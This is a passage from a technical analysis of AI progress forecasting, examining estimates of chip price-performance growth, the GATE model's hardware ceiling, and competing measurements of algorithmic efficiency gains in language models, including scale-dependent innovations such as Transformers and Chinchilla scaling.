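| λ = 1, returns of 5.2 | 63% | 88% |
| λ = 0.4, returns of 5.2 | 42% | 88% |
| λ = 0.14, returns of 5.2 | 32% | 88% |
| λ = 0.14, returns of 1.8 (*GATE*'s defaults) | 28% | 31% |

So λ matters more than the returns to research in a forecast for the next ten years, but the evidence for λ is much weaker. Historical growth rates of spending and efficiency give a fairly good estimate of the ratio λ/φ but little information about λ alone, which is why *GATE* had to take a value from a chess program.

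Another uncertainty is which research to count. Davidson used the whole semiconductor industry, but he notes that research aimed at AI chips was much smaller, perhaps a few billion dollars a year, and had probably grown faster, so counting only that research would lower the estimated returns. For example, GPUs used in machine learning improved at about 33% a year, while Nvidia's research budget grew at 14% a year between 2005 and 2021, which gives returns of 2.4 when the first rate is divided by the second. That is too low as an estimate for the industry, because Nvidia's chips also benefit from research at TSMC and at ASML, which makes the lithography machines. Davidson expects the narrow definition to be more useful over short periods, when engineers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, and the broad one over long periods, when progress requires new kinds of hardware.

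### Recent trends in chip price-performance

Davidson's GPU figure comes from *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an Epoch AI analysis of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their FLOP per second per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. A later study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, also compiled data on 47 accelerators that researchers had used for notable AI experiments since 2010. For the newest chips, Epoch AI combined prices and sales of 24 models from 2023 to 2025, giving more weight to the chips on which buyers spent the most:

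| Chips | Period | Doubling time of performance per dollar | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 32% |
| Top GPUs among them | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years | 26% |
| GPUs among them typical of AI research | 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | 40% |
| Machine learning accelerators | From 2010 | 2.1 years | 39% |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 49% |

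*GATE*'s default of 32% matches the first row, which includes many chips that nobody buys for AI. Chips used for AI have long improved faster. The latest estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That range includes the older rates of 39% and 40%, so the estimate is weak evidence of an acceleration, but it is stronger evidence that *GATE*'s default is too low because the whole range is above 32%.

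Even that interval may be too narrow, since the data cover only twelve quarters and one major change of chip generation. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. The next generation could therefore change the estimated trend considerably.

The newer rate does fit the growth in purchases of computing power, which have risen 2.5-fold a year while spending has risen by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows a similar pattern in training runs, with cost growing 3.5-fold a year and computation fivefold. Measured in orders of magnitude, better price-performance therefore accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

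Davidson's model implied that FLOP per dollar would grow more slowly during the 2020s because growth in cumulative research spending was slowing. If that spending grew by 4% to 5% a year, and each doubling of it produced 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar, then FLOP per dollar would rise by 23% to 30% a year. Actual growth since 2023 has been faster. Davidson had warned that a narrower definition of research might reverse the prediction, and a rapid rise in spending on AI chip design would explain why the prediction was too low.

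### Lower precision and other sources of gain

Some gains in FLOP per dollar come from using less precise numbers. A chip can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits reduces the circuitry and energy needed for each operation. Halving the number of bits typically lets a chip perform about twice as many operations per second. If hardware efficiency is measured by counting operations, it would appear to double even if nothing else about the chip had improved.

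Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring every GPU at 32-bit precision. But developers now train AI models at lower precision, so a 32-bit series misses speed gains at the precisions they use. For its 49% estimate, Epoch AI instead multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers gets the same score as one that performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

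This removes the part of the gain that is proportional to the reduction in bits. If halving the bits makes a chip three times as fast, the extra factor of 1.5 still counts as progress. The 49% therefore roughly estimates improvement at constant precision, and raw operations per dollar can grow faster. If developers had halved their precision once between early 2023 and the end of 2025, operations per dollar would have almost doubled every year.

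Whether those extra operations belong in H is debatable. Early attempts to train with fewer bits often made models worse, and researchers needed new methods to prevent this. A forecaster who counts the benefit as hardware progress must leave it out of algorithmic progress to avoid counting it twice in effective compute.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to research. In Epoch AI's data, an H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave 25% more performance per dollar than one bought in early 2023, because its price had fallen from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation had made each dollar worth less. Google's TPU v6e appears almost six times as cost-effective as the H100, partly because Epoch AI values it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. If competition forced Nvidia to accept lower margins, H would rise without any new research, which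 the research equation doesn't account for.

### The limit on hardware efficiency

Left alone, the research equation would let H grow without limit. *GATE* prevents this by multiplying the growth rate by a ceiling function:

*Λ(H) = (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀)*

H₀ is the starting efficiency, 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar, and H_max is the highest that chips could ever reach, which *GATE* sets at 10²³. The function measures how much of the distance between them remains, in orders of magnitude. It equals 1 at the start and falls to 0 at the limit. With research spending held at $100 billion, the growth rate of H changes as follows:

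| Improvement in H since the start | Growth rate without the ceiling | Growth rate with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 10-fold | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| 100-fold | 19.3% | 11.6% |
| 1,000-fold | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| 10,000-fold | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| 100,000-fold | 11.3% | 0% |

The ceiling slows progress long before chips get near it. After a tenfold improvement, it has already cut the growth rate by a fifth, even though chips are still 10,000 times less efficient than the limit. Real technologies might instead improve at full speed until they come close to a physical barrier. Davidson's model also lowers the returns to research as chips approach their limit. His historical estimates give this some support, since returns fell from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the following decade, but the higher figure for GPUs makes that evidence less clear.

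*GATE* derives the limit from the cost of electricity, using a method from Davidson. It starts with an estimate that CMOS, the transistor technology in today's chips, could at best perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. It then assumes that the price of electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, enough for roughly 10²⁴ operations. Spreading these over a ten-year chip life gives 10²³ per year.

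The estimate of 5 × 10¹⁵ applies to 4-bit numbers, but the starting value of H uses the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. The paper puts the 16-bit limit at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which would lower the cap to about 10²². At 16-bit precision, chips can therefore improve by four orders of magnitude, and the fifth comes from switching to 4-bit numbers.

The ten-year life also conflicts with *GATE*'s depreciation rate of 30% a year, which implies that the average chip lasts a little over three years. Using that shorter lifetime would raise the cap about threefold and offset part of the precision error.

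A more basic problem is that H measures operations per dollar spent on hardware, while the cap counts only dollars spent on electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so running it for ten years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs around $6,000, a fifth of its purchase price. To reach the cap, manufacturers would have to make chips so cheaply that electricity was almost the only cost. The paper acknowledges that other bottlenecks could stop progress before energy does, and it allows the cap to range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Through the cap alone, a tenfold improvement in H would cut the growth rate by a third at the bottom of that range and by a seventh at the top.

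## How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

Unlike chips, algorithmic efficiency has no market price, so researchers have to infer it by comparing models from different dates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, collects estimates of how fast efficiency has grown in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. Including their error bars, the estimates range from 1.1× to 300× a year. They vary this much partly because data are thin and partly because researchers measure different things.

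### Holding performance fixed

The most direct method is to hold performance fixed and track how much computation later models need to match it. Hernandez and Brown did this using AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. They retrained later designs, mostly from public code, and calculated the computation each needed by multiplying the operations per image, the images per pass through the data, and the passes needed to match AlexNet.

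By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes, and each pass took half the computation. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, growing about 1.7× a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

Small choices affect the total. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a network learns, which often raised the measured efficiency of later designs two- to fourfold while barely changing their final accuracy. The annual rate is less sensitive to these choices, since a 30-fold gain over seven years is still 1.6× a year.

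A 2022 study of vision models by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found faster progress. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, takes its baseline from their estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5×) a year, with an 80% interval from 1.8× to 6×. The tool then applies a "domain transfer multiplier", because algorithms for transformative AI may improve at a different pace from image-recognition algorithms.

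### Fitting a trend to many language models

Language models have no equivalent of the AlexNet series that covers a decade. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) instead fitted a scaling law with a time trend to hundreds of published models. A simplified version of such an equation is:

*log(L − E) = constant − α × log C − α × g × t*

L is the model's error in predicting text, E is the part of that error no model can remove, C is training compute, and t is the year. The exponent α sets how much the error falls as compute grows, and g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. A regression estimates one coefficient for compute and one for time, and g is the time coefficient divided by the compute coefficient.

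The growth of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training is commonly put at about 3× a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites a cumulative gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, while physical compute grew by seven orders of magnitude. Over eleven years, that gain works out to 2.5× a year, which the popular figure rounds up to 3×. Growth of 3× a year would have produced a 177,000-fold gain over the same period.

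Compute and algorithmic efficiency both grew over the same years, so the regression estimates their combined effect on error much more precisely than the contribution of each. Suppose that training compute grows 4.1× a year and the removable part of the error falls by 12% a year. If α is 0.05, effective compute must grow 12-fold a year, which means algorithms improve 3× a year. If α is 0.04, algorithms improve 5.6× a year, and if α is 0.06, they improve only 2× a year.

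### Whitfill's objection

The equation also assumes that all models from the same year have equally good algorithms. In 2025 Parker Whitfill, an economist who now works at METR, argued that this could bias the estimate badly, because developers differ in skill as well as in compute.

A hypothetical case illustrates the bias. Algorithms become 2× as efficient each year on average, and compute grows 4.1× a year. In any given year, a developer with ten times a rival's compute also has algorithms that are 1.6 times as efficient. The regression then attributes some of the benefit of better algorithms to compute, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is 1.4× a year. If the rival's algorithms are instead 1.6 times as efficient, because the bigger developer has relied on spending rather than ingenuity, the estimate is 3.4×.

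The estimate could therefore be biased in either direction, but attention has gone to the possibility that it is too high. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill's argument allows for a growth rate up to nine times slower than the 2024 figure, which would turn 3× a year into 1.13× and the 22,000-fold gain into a threefold one. Gundlach and colleagues describe the correction as reducing estimated progress by about an order of magnitude. If that refers to the cumulative gain, 2,200-fold would remain, or 2× a year, a much smaller reduction than Whitfill's argument allows.

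Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, conceded that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still believes that efficiency grows severalfold each year, because other approaches give similar rates. One compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They used about the same training compute, but the newer one scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among GPT models to calculate that efficiency grew 2× to 5× a year.

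*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two more figures close to 3×. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025. *Price of Progress*, another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated around 3× from falling prices for open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. These figures don't strictly replicate a regression on training compute, but they also don't depend on the assumption that Whitfill criticized.

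The comparison with GPT-3 is the most useful check on the extreme version of the objection. At 1.13× a year, five years of progress would multiply efficiency by 1.8, while Ho's range implies a factor of 32 to 3,000. Training aimed at exam questions may have inflated the newer model's score, but for the 1.13× rate to be right, it would have to explain nearly all of the gap. Whitfill's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the precision of the 3× estimate, but a weaker reason to think progress has been slow.

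### Comparing capability scores

To get around the short life of individual benchmarks, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, which also underlies the ECI. They then separated algorithms from compute with a simple equation:

*capability = k × log(training compute) + b*

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To separate the effect of compute from that of time, k was estimated within families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Three families, all from Meta, had enough data: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168.

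With k fixed, each model's b can be calculated from its compute and capability. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

That estimate depends heavily on twelve models from one company. The LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families give estimates of 5× and 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1× and 50× a year.

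They also tried other ways of analysing the data:

| Approach | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from model families, most capable models (main estimate) | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from model families, models with the best algorithms | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models together, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| k from all models together, models with the best algorithms | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
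| Ordinary regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Falling compute within narrow bands of capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

The estimates of k from all models together are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted to all of them overstates the effect of compute. Even so, the estimates in the table vary too much to treat 6× as a measurement like AlexNet's 44-fold figure.

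The researchers also directly compared models with nearly equal training compute. At a given level of compute, capability typically rose by 0.4 units a year, though the rate ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 across levels. With k at 0.168, a gain of 0.4 units is equivalent to using about 11 times the compute, which is close to the median from the capability bands. Both comparisons rest on a handful of models per group, and two models released close together can greatly distort the results. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year.

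### Speed records

A contest can replace much of this statistical work. Organisers set a small training task and a target score, and entrants compete to reach the target in the least time or at the lowest cost. Researchers don't have to estimate undisclosed training budgets, and the ratio of the old record to the new one measures the improvement directly.

The longest series for language models concerns GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the time by a factor of 700 for reaching GPT-2's pre-training error. That is about 2.5× a year, close to the 2024 regression's estimate, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about differences between developers.

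However, records in time or money can reflect more than better algorithms. Entrants in an earlier contest, DawnBench, cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown measured only a tenfold fall in the number of operations needed for the same accuracy. Much of the rest came from newer chips, cheaper cloud rental and software that used the chips more fully. Records also reflect years of tuning for one small task, and the techniques used may help less on a training run a million times larger.

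### Catching up with the frontier

The highest recent estimates describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. The identity for the largest training run should use frontier progress, the improvement that better algorithms bring to the most capable models at a given level of compute.

Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers learn from the leader. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The follower saves compute, but only because someone has already trained the larger model. Followers also benefit from knowing that a result is possible, and sometimes from published details of how the leader achieved it. However,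 progress could be faster at the frontier if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns there, because better algorithms might then matter more.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated catch-up progress, the rate at which the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls, among models released from 2023 to 2025. It used compute figures from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, the analyst fitted a line to the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median line shows required compute falling 16× a year. A weighted average of the logarithmic slopes gives 57×, which the title rounds to 60×.

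The slopes vary widely. For a score of 45, the line falls 30,000× a year, but it is based on only six models released within seven months. Removing that score lowers the weighted average from 57× to 25×, so the median is a better summary. MIRI expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, after also taking other studies into account.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Comparison with such models exaggerates the efficiency gains of later ones. When the analyst removed both models, the average was 44× and the median was still 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim.

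He maintained that the method was unreliable because its results depended so much on choices that should hardly matter. He also thought it was likely to overestimate progress, because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Even so, he agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up. He forecast that the least compute used by any model matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in the year to late September 2026. That would be a 13-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from about 4-fold to 60-fold. The remaining disagreement was over how much of such a fall should count as algorithmic progress.

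### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Vision models | 2.5× |
| GPT-2 record, from Cunningham and colleagues | Pre-training error on a small task, 2019–2026 | 2.5× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language-model pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | All stages of training | 3.5× |
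| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark capability | 6× |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10× |
| MIRI | Catching up on benchmarks | 16–57× |

The first four estimates in the table fall between 1.7× and 3× and measure efficiency gains in training to a fixed accuracy or prediction error. The higher estimates also cover post-training, benchmarks or catch-up.

Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after pre-training, such as rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. A post-training method that doubles a model's exam score may not reduce its error in predicting general text. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that has advanced the frontier since late 2024 is a reasoning model, which is post-trained with rewards for correct solutions and works through a problem at length before answering. Measures of pre-training miss most of that improvement.

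Estimates that cover all stages of training also disagree. Cunningham and colleagues list 3.5× from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and 10× from Ho's newsletter. Ho's number is a personal best guess with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Reliable figures for post-training compute would help, but developers have published too few to establish a trend.

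Reasoning models also complicate the definition because they get some of their performance by using more compute each time they answer. Shah therefore questions whether training compute still represents the compute needed to get a result. If a measure ignores the extra inference compute, a shift from training to inference looks like a gain in efficiency.

Better data may explain more of the gains than better algorithms do. If efficiency grew 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be nearly a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that architecture alone could account for this, since the two designs are not very different. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic material aimed at the skills they want. He suspects that the older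 Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam more accurately than Qwen3, but no benchmark tests this knowledge.

If he is right, part of the measured gain comes from no longer using compute to learn unwanted knowledge. That is useful, but it is weaker evidence of how efficiently a model could learn something that nobody has prepared data for. Preparing data also costs money. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies, each have annual revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI developers.

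Deliberate tuning for benchmarks seems to be a smaller problem, at least in the one direct test. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers had reported results on with benchmarks they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Distillation alone doesn't explain the high estimates either. Including distilled models changed the main result only from 6× to 5×, though outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled. Some of the remaining gap may come from innovations that save more compute in larger training runs.

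Every estimate that extends past 2024 also leaves out closed models, such as OpenAI's o1, when nobody has a reliable estimate of their training compute. The MIRI analyst suspected that this exaggerates catch-up. If o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, the line for that level should start lower and fall less steeply. Shah instead expected the missing models to bias the estimates downwards. Neither can show they are right without compute figures that the developers have not released.

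### What the spread does to a forecast

A gain of 3× a year compounds to 27× after three years, and a gain of 10× a year compounds to 1,000×. *GATE*'s initial rate of about 2× a year gives only 8× over the same period, so its default is low compared with nearly every estimate for language models.

How much this changes the time needed to cross the four orders of magnitude between Davidson's two milestones depends on how fast training compute grows. If it keeps growing fivefold a year, the effective compute of the largest run grows by that much in 3.4 years with algorithms improving 3× a year, or in 2.4 years at 10×. If training compute stops growing, the times are 8.4 and 4 years.

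The choice matters less to a forecaster who uses past data to estimate how much effective compute a gain in capability requires. If the forecaster assumes algorithms improved 3× a year when they actually improved 10×, they will underestimate both how fast effective compute grows and how much of it each gain requires. These errors cancel, leaving the forecast date unchanged, as long as compute and algorithmic efficiency keep growing at their past rates.

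Differences between estimates of algorithmic progress no longer cancel out when one input slows down. With compute growing fivefold a year, algorithms contribute 41% of the growth in effective compute if they improve 3× a year and 59% if they improve 10×. If spending stalled and compute stopped growing, capability would advance at about two-fifths of its former pace on the first estimate and three-fifths on the second. Both figures assume that algorithms would keep improving as fast as before, even though researchers would have no additional compute for experiments.

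## When efficiency gains depend on the scale of computing

Effective compute assumes that an algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small training runs as in large ones. But some of the most important algorithms of the past decade seem to save far more in large runs. Researchers with no additional compute could still invent better algorithms, but they would benefit less from some of them. Part of what studies measure as algorithmic progress may therefore come from buying more chips.

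### Parallel and diverging curves

The compute-equivalent gain of a new algorithm is the factor by which the old algorithm's compute would have to rise to match it. Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as a function of scale, f(C), where C is the compute used with the old algorithm:

*the new algorithm with compute C / f(C) performs as well as the old algorithm with compute C*

Suppose the removable part of a model's error equals a × C^(−α), which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. If two algorithms have the same exponent α, their lines are parallel and f is constant. If the new algorithm has a larger exponent, its line is steeper and f grows in proportion to C^(1 − α_old/α_new).

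With exponents of 0.06 and 0.08, for example, the gain is proportional to C^0.25, so it rises tenfold whenever C rises by four orders of magnitude. The table compares a hypothetical algorithm of this kind with one that always saves a factor of five:

| Compute with the old algorithm | Compute with the parallel algorithm | Gain | Compute with the steeper algorithm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5× | 10¹⁶ | 1× |
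| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 5× | 10¹⁹ | 10× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²³ | 5× | 10²² | 100× |

A researcher who tested both algorithms at 10¹⁶ FLOP would keep the parallel one and discard the steeper one, even though the steeper one needs only a twentieth as much compute in the largest run. "The gain at 10²² FLOP" also becomes ambiguous. For the steeper algorithm, the gain is 100× if that algorithm uses 10²² FLOP, but only 32× if the old one does.

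### Small gains on small models

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold efficiency gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 to individual inventions. They began with a tiny, 3.6-million-parameter version of a modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed error.

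Most components made little difference. Changing the learning-rate schedule reduced the compute needed by less than 5%. A newer activation function, the step that lets a network represent non-linear patterns, reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and a better way of encoding word order reduced it by 1.44. A modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, reduced it by 1.67. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the signals before each layer's main computation instead of after it.

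The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to Transformers from an older type of network, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For the changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that modern components work well together, so replacing one does more harm than replacing them all. The size of the shortfall depends on the method, since their 1.33-fold figure comes from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7-fold.

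Other experiments also give differing results on how well gains combine. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added three improvements to a model with about 50 million parameters. The combined gain was 3.48, only slightly below the 3.65 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a much larger loss. Patel and Han trained models with recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on simple exam questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain, for a product of 44. When they changed both at once, efficiency grew by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. They describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding the separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. However, a forecaster who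 multiplied the gains would overstate the total by a factor of about three.

This is a problem for estimates built up from a list of inventions. Measurements that compare whole systems, such as the records for training GPT-2, already include any interactions.

Even under generous assumptions, the results from these small models can't explain a 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9-fold gain by published estimates of the gains from better datasets, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network at a time. The total was about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

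### Two changes that grow with scale

Before Transformers, a common design for language models was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while a Transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once during training. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same kind of text, and tuned the learning rate for each.

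The Transformer's error (exponent 0.093) fell faster with compute than the LSTM's (0.067). On the fitted curves, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reduce the removable error to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. The Transformer itself needs about 27 times as much compute to reach 2.5 as to reach 3.4. At 2017 compute budgets, the curves imply that an LSTM needs about 77 times as much compute as a Transformer.

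A Transformer with components from 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to a modern Transformer's, so later refinements shifted the curve but barely changed its slope. Changing the optimiser also had little effect on the slope.

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide training compute between model size and data. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so with fixed compute, a larger model must train on less data. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws favoured larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues introduced a model called Chinchilla and found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. For a run of 10²³ FLOP, the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix give 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, and about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens under Chinchilla's.

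Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules perform almost equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP. By the same formulas, switching to Chinchilla's rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 7 at 10²³ FLOP and 18 at 10²⁴. These savings are calculated rather than measured by experiment, and the calculation assumes that developers once followed Kaplan's rule. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models it is unclear which rule the developers used.

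They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the budget of a notable model in 2023. Their total gain over LSTMs is 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including an assumed doubling from mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |

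Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate and works out to 2.1× a year. It leaves out better data and better ways of splitting text because the evidence on them is so uncertain, but they could explain most of the difference.

### How far the curves can be trusted

The total depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI, discussing the first version of the study, notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. To match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude beyond those runs. The result also depends on which model is given the budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If it is the LSTM, the published curves imply a gain of about 230-fold from the first two changes, rather than 1,300-fold.

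Extrapolating further also magnifies the effect of small errors in the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% and kept the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total efficiency gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over eleven years, this is 1.8× to 2.6× a year, so the annual rate is less sensitive to these errors than the total. In every version, the two scale-dependent changes explained most of the gain.

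The comparison may have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They used a single-layer LSTM because a second layer made it worse at every size they tested, but an LSTM built for a compute budget 100,000 times larger might well benefit from more layers. Earlier studies disagree about whether a network's design affects the exponent. Several found that it hardly does, while Droppo and Elibol's 2021 study of acoustic models found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs.

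Sanderson and colleagues tested scale dependence more directly, by training models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They expected some innovations to help at any scale and others to need large amounts of compute:

| Change | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Needs scale | 0.52× | 0.96× |
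| Multi-query attention | Needs scale | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary position encoding | Helps at any scale | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | Helps at any scale | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| The previous two plus FlashAttention | Helps at any scale | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The innovations that were expected to need scale did improve in the larger model, but only enough to stop hurting performance. The gains that were expected to hold at any scale shrank, which doesn't fit the classification well. Some of the numbers are also questionable. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower error than the baseline, so its gain should be at least 1 under the paper's formula. The comparison covers only two model sizes, and they are too close together to establish a trend.

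Other work suggests that more gains depend on scale than those from the two changes in Gundlach and colleagues' total. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one reporting a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of two. The article also cites a study in which filtering training data helped small runs but hurt sufficiently large ones.

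None of these experiments covers post-training. Forethought expects the gain from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions, to depend on scale because a weak model rarely produces a correct solution to reward. It calls the evidence suggestive, and nobody has measured the gain at different scales.

### What buying compute contributes to algorithmic progress

If efficiency gains grow with scale, measured efficiency can rise without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with compute growing at the historical rate of 4.1× a year. The model's efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary modern Transformer. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without a reference algorithm and an assumption about how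 compute grows.

The choice of reference also changes how much an increase in compute counts. With the fitted exponents, a 1% increase in a Transformer's compute raises the equivalent LSTM compute by about 1.4%. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, compute would then have a larger elasticity than algorithms, which simply multiplying the two can't represent. They acknowledge that a fuller measure of algorithmic efficiency would include its dependence on scale.

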